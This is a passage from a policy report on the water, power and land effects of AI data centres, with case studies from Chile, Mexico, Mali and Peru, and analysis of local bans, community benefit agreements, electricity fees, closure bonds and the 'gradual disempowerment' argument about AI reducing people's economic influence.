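| Evaporation, at an older industry average | 1.8 | 4.3 million |
| Microsoft's average, 2024 | 0.30 | 720,000 |
| Amazon's average, 2024 | 0.15 | 360,000 |
| Closed loop with air-cooled equipment | Close to 0 | Very little |

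The company averages combine sites with different designs and climates. Many sites use outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only on hot days, when other users also need more water. A site can therefore have a low annual average and still need a lot of water in the driest month. The term "closed loop" can also mislead, because it may describe only the pipes that carry heat away from the chips. If a cooling tower then removes the heat from the building, the site still consumes water.

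Generating a data centre's electricity usually consumes more water than cooling the data centre. Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion. The second figure is about 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than a coal plant with cooling towers consumes, so it probably includes a lot of evaporation from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Some of that evaporation would happen without the data centres.

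Adding the two figures gives a data centre's total water footprint but doesn't show who might run short, because the power plant may be in another river basin. Air cooling usually needs more electricity than evaporative cooling. If it used an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hour for each kilowatt-hour of computing, and the power plant consumed 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would save 1.8 litres at the data centre and consume an extra 0.2 litres at the power plant. That would benefit a town with a shrinking aquifer, unless the power plant draws on the same aquifer.

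### Cerrillos: from water permit to redesign

In Chile, a right to use water is separate from the land, and its holder can sell it without involving neighbours who depend on the same aquifer. Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, in the Santiago area, that could pump up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. Actual use would probably have been well below this maximum.

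Chile's environmental authorities approved the project in early 2020, about ten years into a severe drought. Residents organised against it, and opponents challenged the approval in an environmental court. In February 2024 the court partly reversed the approval because the assessment had not properly accounted for how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would start the application again and use air cooling.

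The residents never had the right to refuse the project, but the challenge succeeded before Google had built it. At Singur, by contrast, the court ruled ten years after the state took the land. Google's new design would take much less water from the aquifer but use more electricity.

### Querétaro: buying water that someone else may not have used

Querétaro, a dry state in central Mexico, has attracted data centres from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Groundwater in Mexico belongs to the nation, and a federal commission, Conagua, grants concessions to pump it. Where an aquifer is overdrawn, Conagua generally can't grant rights to more water, so companies have often acquired concessions from existing users such as farmers.

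Transferring an existing water concession may increase the total amount pumped. Suppose a farmer has a concession for 100 million litres a year but pumps only 60 million. If a company acquires the whole concession and uses all of it, the aquifer loses an extra 40 million litres a year, even though no one has granted a new right. The company pays the farmer but not the neighbours with shallow wells. A reform in late 2025 barred holders from transferring concessions privately and made Conagua responsible for reassigning them, which should make it easier to check whether a transfer would increase pumping.

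The recorded water concessions for data centres are small. In 2024 the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported one of about 25 million litres a year for Microsoft and another of about 20 million for Ascenty, a data centre operator. A 100-megawatt site with older cooling towers would use 25 million litres in six days. The figures are consistent with state officials' argument that modern data centres need little water, but a company can also get water from a city's supply or an industrial park's concession, and that use would not appear under its own name. Residents who were short of water in the 2024 drought had no easy way to check how much the data centres were using.

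### Farmland deals that were also water deals

Some plantation investors wanted the water as much as the land. In 2008, Mali gave a Libyan state-backed company, Malibya, 100,000 hectares for 50 years in the Office du Niger, a large public irrigation scheme on the Niger River. The company paid no rent but was to develop the land and pay fees for water. According to the Oakland Institute's 2011 study of Mali, the agreement promised Malibya unrestricted water from June to December. From January to May, when the river is low, Malibya was to grow crops that needed less water.

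Small farmers in the scheme already had too little water to irrigate all their land in the dry season, and fishers and herders downstream depend on the Niger's annual flood. None of them were parties to the agreement. Malibya built a canal about 40 kilometres long, destroying homes and gardens along the route. The project stalled after Libya's government fell in 2011, before the wider water shortage that critics feared could develop.

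Water did run short in Peru's Ica valley, where exporters use groundwater to grow asparagus in the desert. *Drop by Drop* (Hepworth and colleagues, 2010), a study for the development charity Progressio, found that the water table was falling by as much as eight metres a year in places. Two wells that served up to 18,500 people dried up. Large farms could afford to drill deeper, while smaller farmers had to pay more for water or stop irrigating.

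The government banned new wells, but exporters could buy land that already had wells and pipe the water to their own fields. The sellers agreed to these deals, but their neighbours lost water, as could also happen with a concession in Querétaro. The farms also created about 10,000 jobs in a poor area, so a simple ban on pumping would have hurt many of the families who were losing water.

Data centres need much less water than farms on this scale. A 100-megawatt data centre with older cooling towers would use about as much water as 105 hectares of desert asparagus, which can take around 15,000 cubic metres per hectare each year. Ica's export farms covered thousands of hectares. But a data centre may take treated drinking water from a town with little to spare, where even a modest amount could matter on the hottest days.

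## Which safeguards would carry over to AI projects, now and at larger scale

Some farmland safeguards would be more useful for data centres than for plantations, and others would be almost irrelevant. For example, a limit on landholdings would rarely affect a data centre, but disclosure may matter more than it does for a plantation because much of the harm reaches people through their electricity bills and water supply.

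### How data centres differ from plantations

Data centres need much less land than farmland projects, so size ceilings would do little. Even Sierra Leone's limit of 5,000 hectares for most investments is about 20 times the combined area of the three Visakhapatnam sites. But a right to refuse is easier to defend for data centres, because a developer can often plan its buildings around one family's field or find another site with a grid connection.

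A finished data centre also needs few workers, so local people can't put much pressure on the company by withholding their labour, and a promise of jobs is a poor substitute for payment. But a data centre is unlikely to cause a lasting shortage of farm workers like the one Addax seems to have caused in Sierra Leone.

Buyers of land for AI projects are far richer than most plantation companies. They can afford to pay replacement cost several times over, and each month of delay may cost them a lot, so residents with a good lawyer have more bargaining power. But fines and lenders' rules constrain these buyers less. Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026) describes an Arizona council member who doubted that new noise limits would work, because operators might treat the fines as a cost of doing business. A company that can borrow from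 bond investors also doesn't need an IFC loan, so it can avoid the IFC's standards.

Governments often treat data centres as strategic. *Where Cloud Meets Cement* (Barakat, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in Chile, the United States, the Netherlands, Mexico and South Africa, and found considerable pressure on local officials to accept projects without consultation. The UK has designated data centres critical national infrastructure. South Africa recently put them on a par with ports, according to *No Data Centers in Anyone's Backyard* (Ramachandran and Sabhikhi, 2026). Strategic status weakens consent rules, which worked badly in farmland deals when a government wanted the project. Courts and paralegals worked better in those cases, so they become more important.

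AI equipment ages quickly, which strengthens the case for exit fees and closure bonds. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks technology companies overestimate how long their chips will remain valuable, and that Microsoft has begun spacing out its investments so that its chips don't all become obsolete together. An owner can put new chips in an old building, but if refitting isn't worth the money, the town could be left with an empty building and other electricity customers with a power line nobody needs. Rules that return unused land help less than fees and bonds, because crops can't grow on land covered in concrete.

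Much of the harm from AI projects falls on people who own no part of the site. A land title cannot protect a tenant from a higher electricity bill, so recorded land rights protect against a smaller share of the harm than they do on a plantation. Disclosure, independent review and fair electricity tariffs protect against more of it.

### What each safeguard could look like

The forms in this table are proposals based on the farmland, electricity and water cases. The last column separates what people have tried from what is only inference.

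| Safeguard | Land | Power | Water | Tried or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written agreement from everyone who would lose a field or a distinct use of the land, after the buyer is named | A public hearing, with an advocate for households, before a large connection | Agreement from the town or users who share the source | Tried on farmland, with mixed results; inferred for power and water |
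| Compensation | A replacement field, or cash if the family prefers it | A minimum bill and an exit fee | A replacement supply before pumping starts | Ohio has tried minimum bills; the water rule is inferred |
| Disclosure | Buyer, draft contract and subsidies, before any vote | Peak demand and who pays for upgrades | Highest daily use and monthly meter readings | Tried in Chile for water; mostly inferred elsewhere |
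| Recorded rights | A joint survey that includes tenants and seasonal users | A public order of who loses supply first in a shortage | A register of actual pumping as well as permits | Mapping helped in Sierra Leone; the rest is inferred |
| Legal help | A lawyer or paralegal whom residents choose | A lawyer and an engineer for household customers | A lawyer and a water specialist | Trials support paralegals, but not on data centres |
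| Independent review | A full review above a set number of megawatts | A forecast of household bills with and without the project | A study of supply in a dry year | A court challenge worked in Chile; the rest is inferred |
| Moratorium | A pause on new and pending applications, with an end date | A pause on large connections until a tariff is ready | A pause on new wells and on transfers of pumping rights | Common for US sites; Peruvian exporters got around a ban on wells |

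Consent is the hardest safeguard to adapt. If every electricity customer could refuse a data centre, a single customer could block it, so a public decision makes more sense for the grid. But a majority vote could leave the people living beside the cooling fans badly off, just as a majority vote on a farmland deal could leave herders without pasture. Those neighbours need a separate vote, or at least an offer to buy their homes at a price that lets them move somewhere similar.

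Where Indigenous peoples live near a site, existing consent rules may apply. In Ceará in north-eastern Brazil, the Anacé have asked federal authorities to stop a data centre for TikTok. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi write that seven Anacé are in a protection programme because of their opposition and that the group has received death threats. Brazil is a party to the ILO convention on Indigenous peoples, so the government has a duty to consult them, but a consultation held under threat would not produce free consent.

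Google's data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, shows how disclosure, legal help and independent review can work together. Chile publishes developers' environmental statements, and in its statement Google projected that the site would use 7.6 million litres of water a day. According to Barakat and colleagues, this disclosure led residents to organise and hire an environmental lawyer. The authorities refused the residents' request for a public consultation because it arrived one day late. The residents still won changes to the project, so the published figure and the court seem to have mattered more than the formal right to comment.

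Disclosure is a weaker safeguard where officials can suppress what people find out. In India, Instagram complied with a law enforcement request to block an investigation into land for the Visakhapatnam project, according to Ramachandran and Sabhikhi. In Cape Town, a housing movement has gone to court over a planned Equinix data centre because the land use application lacks details of the centre's electricity use, emissions and diesel generators. An authority could avoid such a dispute by refusing to consider an incomplete application.

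A developer should pay for residents' lawyers and experts without choosing them. Addax paid the law firm that represented landowners in Sierra Leone, which gave the firm a reason to please the company. A public body could instead collect a fixed fee with each application and let residents decide whom to hire. No one has tested this on data centres, but the fee would be tiny compared with the cost of a large campus.

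### Bans and moratoria

American towns have moved quickly from complaining about data centres to restricting them. *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, reviews 42 local measures, 33 of them from 2026. Of the 42, 14 were moratoria and 23 were zoning rules. Towns typically paused new projects because their zoning codes did not mention data centres, then used the time to write rules on noise, water and distance from homes.

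Voters have been even tougher. In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a permanent data centre ban that only another ballot measure can overturn (GovTech, *These SoCal Residents Are Nation's First to Ban Data Centers*, 2026). By 4 November, voters around the country had decided 47 local measures and chosen tighter control in 46, according to Ballotpedia's count (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Eight Maine towns approved bans in that month's elections, though only North Berwick's was permanent (O'Connor, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*, 2026). New York's governor had ordered the first statewide pause on data centre permits in July.

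These measures are stronger than Cambodia's moratorium on land concessions, which the government itself could get around. Edmond, Oklahoma, cannot accept applications for rezoning or building permits for data centres until the end of June 2027. But a pause on new applications does little about projects already approved. Similarly, Marana's stricter noise limit will not apply to two large data centre plans that the council had approved nine months earlier.

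Local governments also have limited powers. GovTech's *North Texas Counties Continue Weighing Data Center Proposals* (2026) reports that Texas counties have few ways to regulate or stop a project. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents tried to hold a referendum on a 2,614-acre data centre zone, but the state's supreme court ruled that zoning was not subject to one. The campaign site *Data Center Opposition Playbook* describes a township near Saline, Michigan, that voted 4–1 against a project. Construction went ahead after a lawsuit alleging that the township's zoning illegally excluded a lawful land use.

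A ban in one place can also move the harm elsewhere. Ramachandran and Sabhikhi argue that opposition in the United States gives companies a reason to build in countries where protest is more dangerous. They don't show how many projects have moved for this reason, and companies also choose sites based on power supply, customers and tax breaks. But the risk is a good reason for companies to apply the same consent and disclosure rules everywhere, rather than only where voters can stop a project.

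Towns that ban data centres also give up the tax revenue they could bring. Third Way's *No Free Ride* describes how Quincy, Washington, used this revenue to replace its hospital, improve its high school and lower residents' property taxes. A town with no rules for data centres has good reason to pause approvals, since it will have much less influence after approving a site. A permanent ban makes more sense where water is scarce or every possible site is close to homes than where the main problem is a bad tax deal.

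### What benefit agreements promise

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on pollution to the people near a project. Cheuk (2026), in *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight*, reports that governors in Pennsylvania, Illinois and Michigan have called for such agreements. Under a Pennsylvania order, the state's environmental agency waits for all local approvals before it reviews a developer's permit application, unless the developer has agreed to sign a benefit agreement and meets other conditions. This gives towns some leverage, because a faster review is worth money to the developer.

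The Federation of American Scientists compared agreements from ten places, most of which it obtained through public records requests. Six of them show how much the terms vary:

| Place | Main promise | What backs it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20.25 million; at most 20,000 gallons of water a day | A bank's letter of credit for the money | No decibel limit; limits on noise complaints |
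| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects | Later owners are bound, and transfers need county approval | New county rules that restrict the site count as a breach |
| Marysville, Ohio | An estimated $1.2 million a year, plus adjustments | A lien to recover up to three years of tax if the site shuts for over a year | A 15-year exemption from property tax on each new building |
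| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years; an offer to buy nearby homes | Mediation, then court | Payments depend on a tax break |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | The city can suspend or end the agreement | An estimated $529 million in tax rebates |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projected payments | Courts can hear most disputes, but cannot order the developer to perform | The developer decides how much to pay |

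Festus comes closest to protecting the nearest neighbours. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet of the site can choose to sell at any time from the first project permit until three years after the authorities allow the building to open. This lets them hear how loud the building is before deciding. Whether this is fair depends on the price, since the noise may already have lowered the market value of their homes.

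Large payments to a town may still be smaller than the tax it gives up. In Cedar Rapids, the community fund is worth about 3% of the estimated tax rebate. The city may still gain overall, because it keeps some of the tax and the developer might have gone elsewhere without the rebate. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% of voters backed a rule that requires voter approval before the city offers a data centre a tax incentive.

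An agreement can also weaken a town's other safeguards. A town that discovers a noise or water problem in year five may have already given up its power to fix it. In DeKalb, Illinois, local rules adopted after the project was approved apply to it only if the developer agrees. Frederick County might have to pay damages if it later reduces how much the developer can build.

### Are the promises enforceable?

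Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* explains that a signed agreement is an enforceable contract. How easily it can be enforced in practice depends on its wording and on who signed it. A court can enforce a payment of $3 million by a certain date much more easily than a plan to hire locally. If the city alone signed with the developer, residents may have no right to sue when the city chooses not to in order to stay on good terms with the developer.

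The federation's guide states that none of the agreements had binding job requirements, but its descriptions show that a few penalise shortfalls. El Paso can cut the developer's tax grants if the developer doesn't create 50 jobs, Warrenton in Missouri can demand more money, and St. Louis's terms include payments for missed hiring targets. These penalties are better than job projections alone, though 50 jobs are few for a site the size of El Paso's.

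There is very little evidence on whether companies have kept their promises. Most of the agreements are recent, and the federation compared their terms, not their results. Several people it interviewed knew of no data centre that had shut down, so the clauses on closure are untested. Farmland investors did not build many of the roads and schools they promised, which is a reason for caution about these promises.

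Secrecy makes compliance harder to check. DeKalb's agreement treats building plans as confidential and lets the developer propose redactions when someone requests public records. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* describes redactions that cover energy, water and cost sharing, the terms neighbours most need to see. A useful agreement would require the company to publish its meter readings every month and would let residents sue directly if a payment is late.

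Even a good community benefits agreement protects only one community. AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that these agreements are much weaker than legislation for this reason. It seems best to put basic protections, such as noise limits and the minimum electricity bill, in law and use agreements for things that differ between towns.

### A lump sum, a lease or a fee on electricity

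The form of payment matters as much as the amount if nobody knows how long the site will last. A one-gigawatt campus running at 80% of capacity uses about 7 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so a fee of $1 per megawatt-hour would raise about $7 million a year. If the campus pays $60 per megawatt-hour for power, the fee adds less than 2% to its electricity costs.

Suppose the town can choose between this fee, a lease that pays $7 million a year and a lump sum of $108 million at the start. The fee and the lease both rise with inflation. At a discount rate of 5% above inflation, all three are worth the same if the campus runs for 30 years. They are worth very different amounts if it closes at the end of year ten and its owner goes bankrupt:

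| Payment | Value if the campus runs for 30 years | Cash received by closure in year ten | Value of that cash at the start | Value if the town also pays $50 million to clear the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | $108 million | $108 million | $108 million | $77 million |
| Indexed lease | $108 million | $70 million | $54 million | $23 million |
| Electricity fee | $108 million | $70 million | $54 million | $23 million |

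All amounts are in constant dollars. The lump sum protects the town best if the campus closes early, but one council could spend it all and leave nothing for later residents. A trust that pays out only part of the fund each year would reduce that risk. The lump sum also wouldn't increase if the campus grew.

With a lease, the town receives the same rent even when the campus is half empty, as long as the tenant can pay. But the rent has to reflect what the site is worth to a data centre. At a farm rent of $300 an acre, a 600-acre campus would bring in only $180,000 a year, and indexing that rent to inflation would keep it just as low in real terms.

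The electricity fee rises with the size of the campus, so it would double if the campus grew from one gigawatt to two. But if the one-gigawatt campus runs at 40% of capacity instead of 80%, the town gets only $3.5 million a year. If the developer opens a fifth of the campus each year for five years, the town receives $56 million in the first ten years instead of $70 million. A minimum annual payment would deal with both low use and a slow start.

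A mixture seems better than any of the three options alone. Half the lump sum plus half the fee would be worth about $81 million if the campus closed after ten years, and the town would still share in the campus's growth. This comes from my own arithmetic, not a tested policy, but charging for electricity is practical.

DeKalb already taxes electricity, but it exempted its developer from half the tax for 20 years. Cedar Rapids collects a fee on data centres' power through the electricity supplier, but agreed to return 75% of the fee. A 75% rebate on the $7 million in this example would leave the town $1.75 million a year.

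### What a closure bond adds

A closure bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer or a bank, that pays to clear a site if its owner doesn't. In the example, it would save the town $50 million in year ten, worth about $31 million at the start. That would raise the value of the lease or fee after closure from $23 million to $54 million. The bond would not replace the 20 years of payments the town had expected.

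Drilling companies commonly have to provide this kind of guarantee before they get a permit (Columbia Law School, *Decommissioning Data Centers*), but data centres mostly have not had to. Neuman (2026), in *Who will clean up when AI data centers become obsolete?*, reports growing concern about who would pay if developers went bankrupt. One Virginia county began work on a decommissioning policy in June (Potomac Local News, *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework*, 2026).

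Marana adopted one of the more detailed rules in October 2026. A developer must provide the guarantee with its development plan, before the town issues any permits. The guarantee must include an extra 15% for unexpected costs, so a $50 million removal job requires a $57.5 million guarantee. If the site stops operating for 12 months, the owner has 180 days to begin removal and a year to finish it. The duty passes to anyone who buys the site, including a lender that takes it over after a default.

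The rule applies only when the whole site is abandoned, so an operator could keep one building running and leave the others empty, Tucson Daily Brief reports. A resident also worried about projects that fail during construction. Town staff replied that the guarantee would already be in place and would apply if the site did not operate for 12 months. A separate bond for each building, with a deadline for finishing construction, would address both problems.

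A parent-company guarantee matters because the company that uses a data centre may not be the one that owes the town money. For its Hyperion project, Meta kept 20% of a joint venture and the investment firm Blue Owl took 80%. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025), the venture borrowed $27 billion that does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. This is a common way to finance a large project, but a town that signs with such a venture should ask the parent company to guarantee the venture's payments.

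An exit payment could cover some of the lost income. A simple version could follow Marysville's right to recover up to three years of tax. If the owner had to pay three years' fees when it closed the site, the town in the example would get another $21 million. The town would need a bond or a lien for this money as well, since a bankrupt company cannot pay it.

### If AI needs far more power

*Powering Progress* (Walker, 2026) puts the power capacity of American data centres at 58 to 64 gigawatts and reports that it could reach 194 gigawatts by 2035. Data centres could then use 20% of the country's electricity, up from 5.9%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do little AI work.

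Even growth on this scale would take little land for buildings. At the density planned for Visakhapatnam, 194 gigawatts of data centres would fit on about 19,000 hectares, the size of one average farm deal in the Land Matrix. Many sites are more spread out, but even ten times that area would be less than 1% of the land in foreign farm deals.

Generating the power could take far more land. By the earlier estimate of 8,000 hectares of solar farms per gigawatt, running 194 gigawatts continuously on solar power would take about 1.6 million hectares. The total would reach the 30 million hectares in foreign farm deals if data centres drew about 3,750 gigawatts, 19 times the 2035 figure. Gas or nuclear power would need less land. At larger scale, safeguards for solar farms and power lines may therefore matter more than those for data centres.

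Protections for single sites would also become less useful, because a hundred projects could each pass a review of their effect on an aquifer or the electricity market and still cause a serious shortage together. Regulators would need limits on the projects' combined effect, such as a cap on pumping from each aquifer and a rule that large users bring new power supplies. They could also reserve a basic amount of electricity and water for each household at a protected price. These proposals are inferences from the Texas price model and the water conflict in Peru, and they have drawbacks: a supply rule would slow down useful projects, and someone would have to subsidize cheap household power.

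### Influence when nobody needs your labour

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that if AI took over most human work, people could lose influence because companies and governments would no longer need them. The argument doesn't assume that an AI system rebels or suddenly seizes control.

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep relying on people will fall behind those that don't. Most income will then no longer go to workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

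The paper compares this with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. It also argues that one loss of influence leads to others. Companies can use their growing wealth to change laws in their favour. If the government responds by giving everyone an income, people come to depend on it just as they lose their leverage over it.

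In the milder version, people stay well off but have less and less say over the economy. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable. A rough calculation shows how this could happen with land. On the assumptions used above, a hectare of solar panels produces about 1,100 megawatt-hours a year, worth $33,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. Few food crops earn that much per hectare, though panels cost far more than seed. If AI raised the price of power, more landowners would have a reason to replace crops with panels.

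People can see some of this coming and use their votes while those votes still count, which is the clearest weakness in the argument. Data centres already need few local workers, yet American voters have restricted them in almost every recent ballot on the issue. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments still depend on those voters as workers and taxpayers elsewhere in the economy. The votes therefore show that a community can influence a company that doesn't need its labour, but not that people could keep that influence if hardly anyone's labour were needed.

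In at least one direct reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and points out that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Local bans, power shortages or a fall in investment could instead slow the process and give governments time to respond, though a slowdown would not by itself restore influence that people had already lost.

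### Would scarce land make its owners rich?

A more hopeful argument is that people with secure title to land could live on rent even if they could not find work. If AI makes labour cheap but still needs land and energy, the price of land should rise, because nobody can produce much more of it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might benefit from growth by owning capital, but they expect people's influence over the economy to shrink anyway.

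Suppose the annual rent on farmland rises from $200 to $2,000 an acre. An owner who leases out 50 acres receives $100,000 a year instead of $10,000. A tenant who farms 50 acres has to pay another $90,000 a year or leave. A city family that owns no land gains nothing and may pay more for food and housing. Scarce land therefore helps the average person only if ownership is widespread or the government taxes the rent and shares the revenue.

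In much of the world, the people who use the land would not receive that rent, because they have no documented title. Higher prices would also give officials and investors a stronger reason to claim the land. Both are good reasons to record customary rights, including those of women, tenants and herders, before demand rises.

Evidence from farmland deals partly supports both arguments. United Fruit's spending on its workers in Costa Rica fits the claim that companies treat people better when they need their labour. But the Congo's rubber companies also needed workers and treated them brutally, so being needed seems to help only people who are free to leave. None of these studies measured what happens to people's political influence when nobody needs their labour, so applying their findings to AI is an inference.

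The evidence on secure title is more direct but just as mixed. Sierra Leone's consent law helped landowners in Ngovokpahun get a much higher rent, but it did not stop the government at Kasafoni. A title gives little protection against a government willing to ignore it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that governments will have less reason to respect people's rights.

Sharing the income more widely would help people who own no land, but a modest local fee could not replace their wages. A fee of $1 per megawatt-hour on data centres with 194 gigawatts of capacity, running at 80% load, would raise about $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $10 for each American household. Paying every household $10,000 a year would take a fee of nearly $1,000 per megawatt-hour, many times the usual price of electricity. Payments that large would have to come from taxes on AI profits, land or other wealth.

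Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. Residents could vote the governor out, but they had no legal right to the full amount. Communities that want a lasting share of AI's income would be safer with a royalty they own, recorded against the site and binding on every later owner, than with a payment that politicians set each year.
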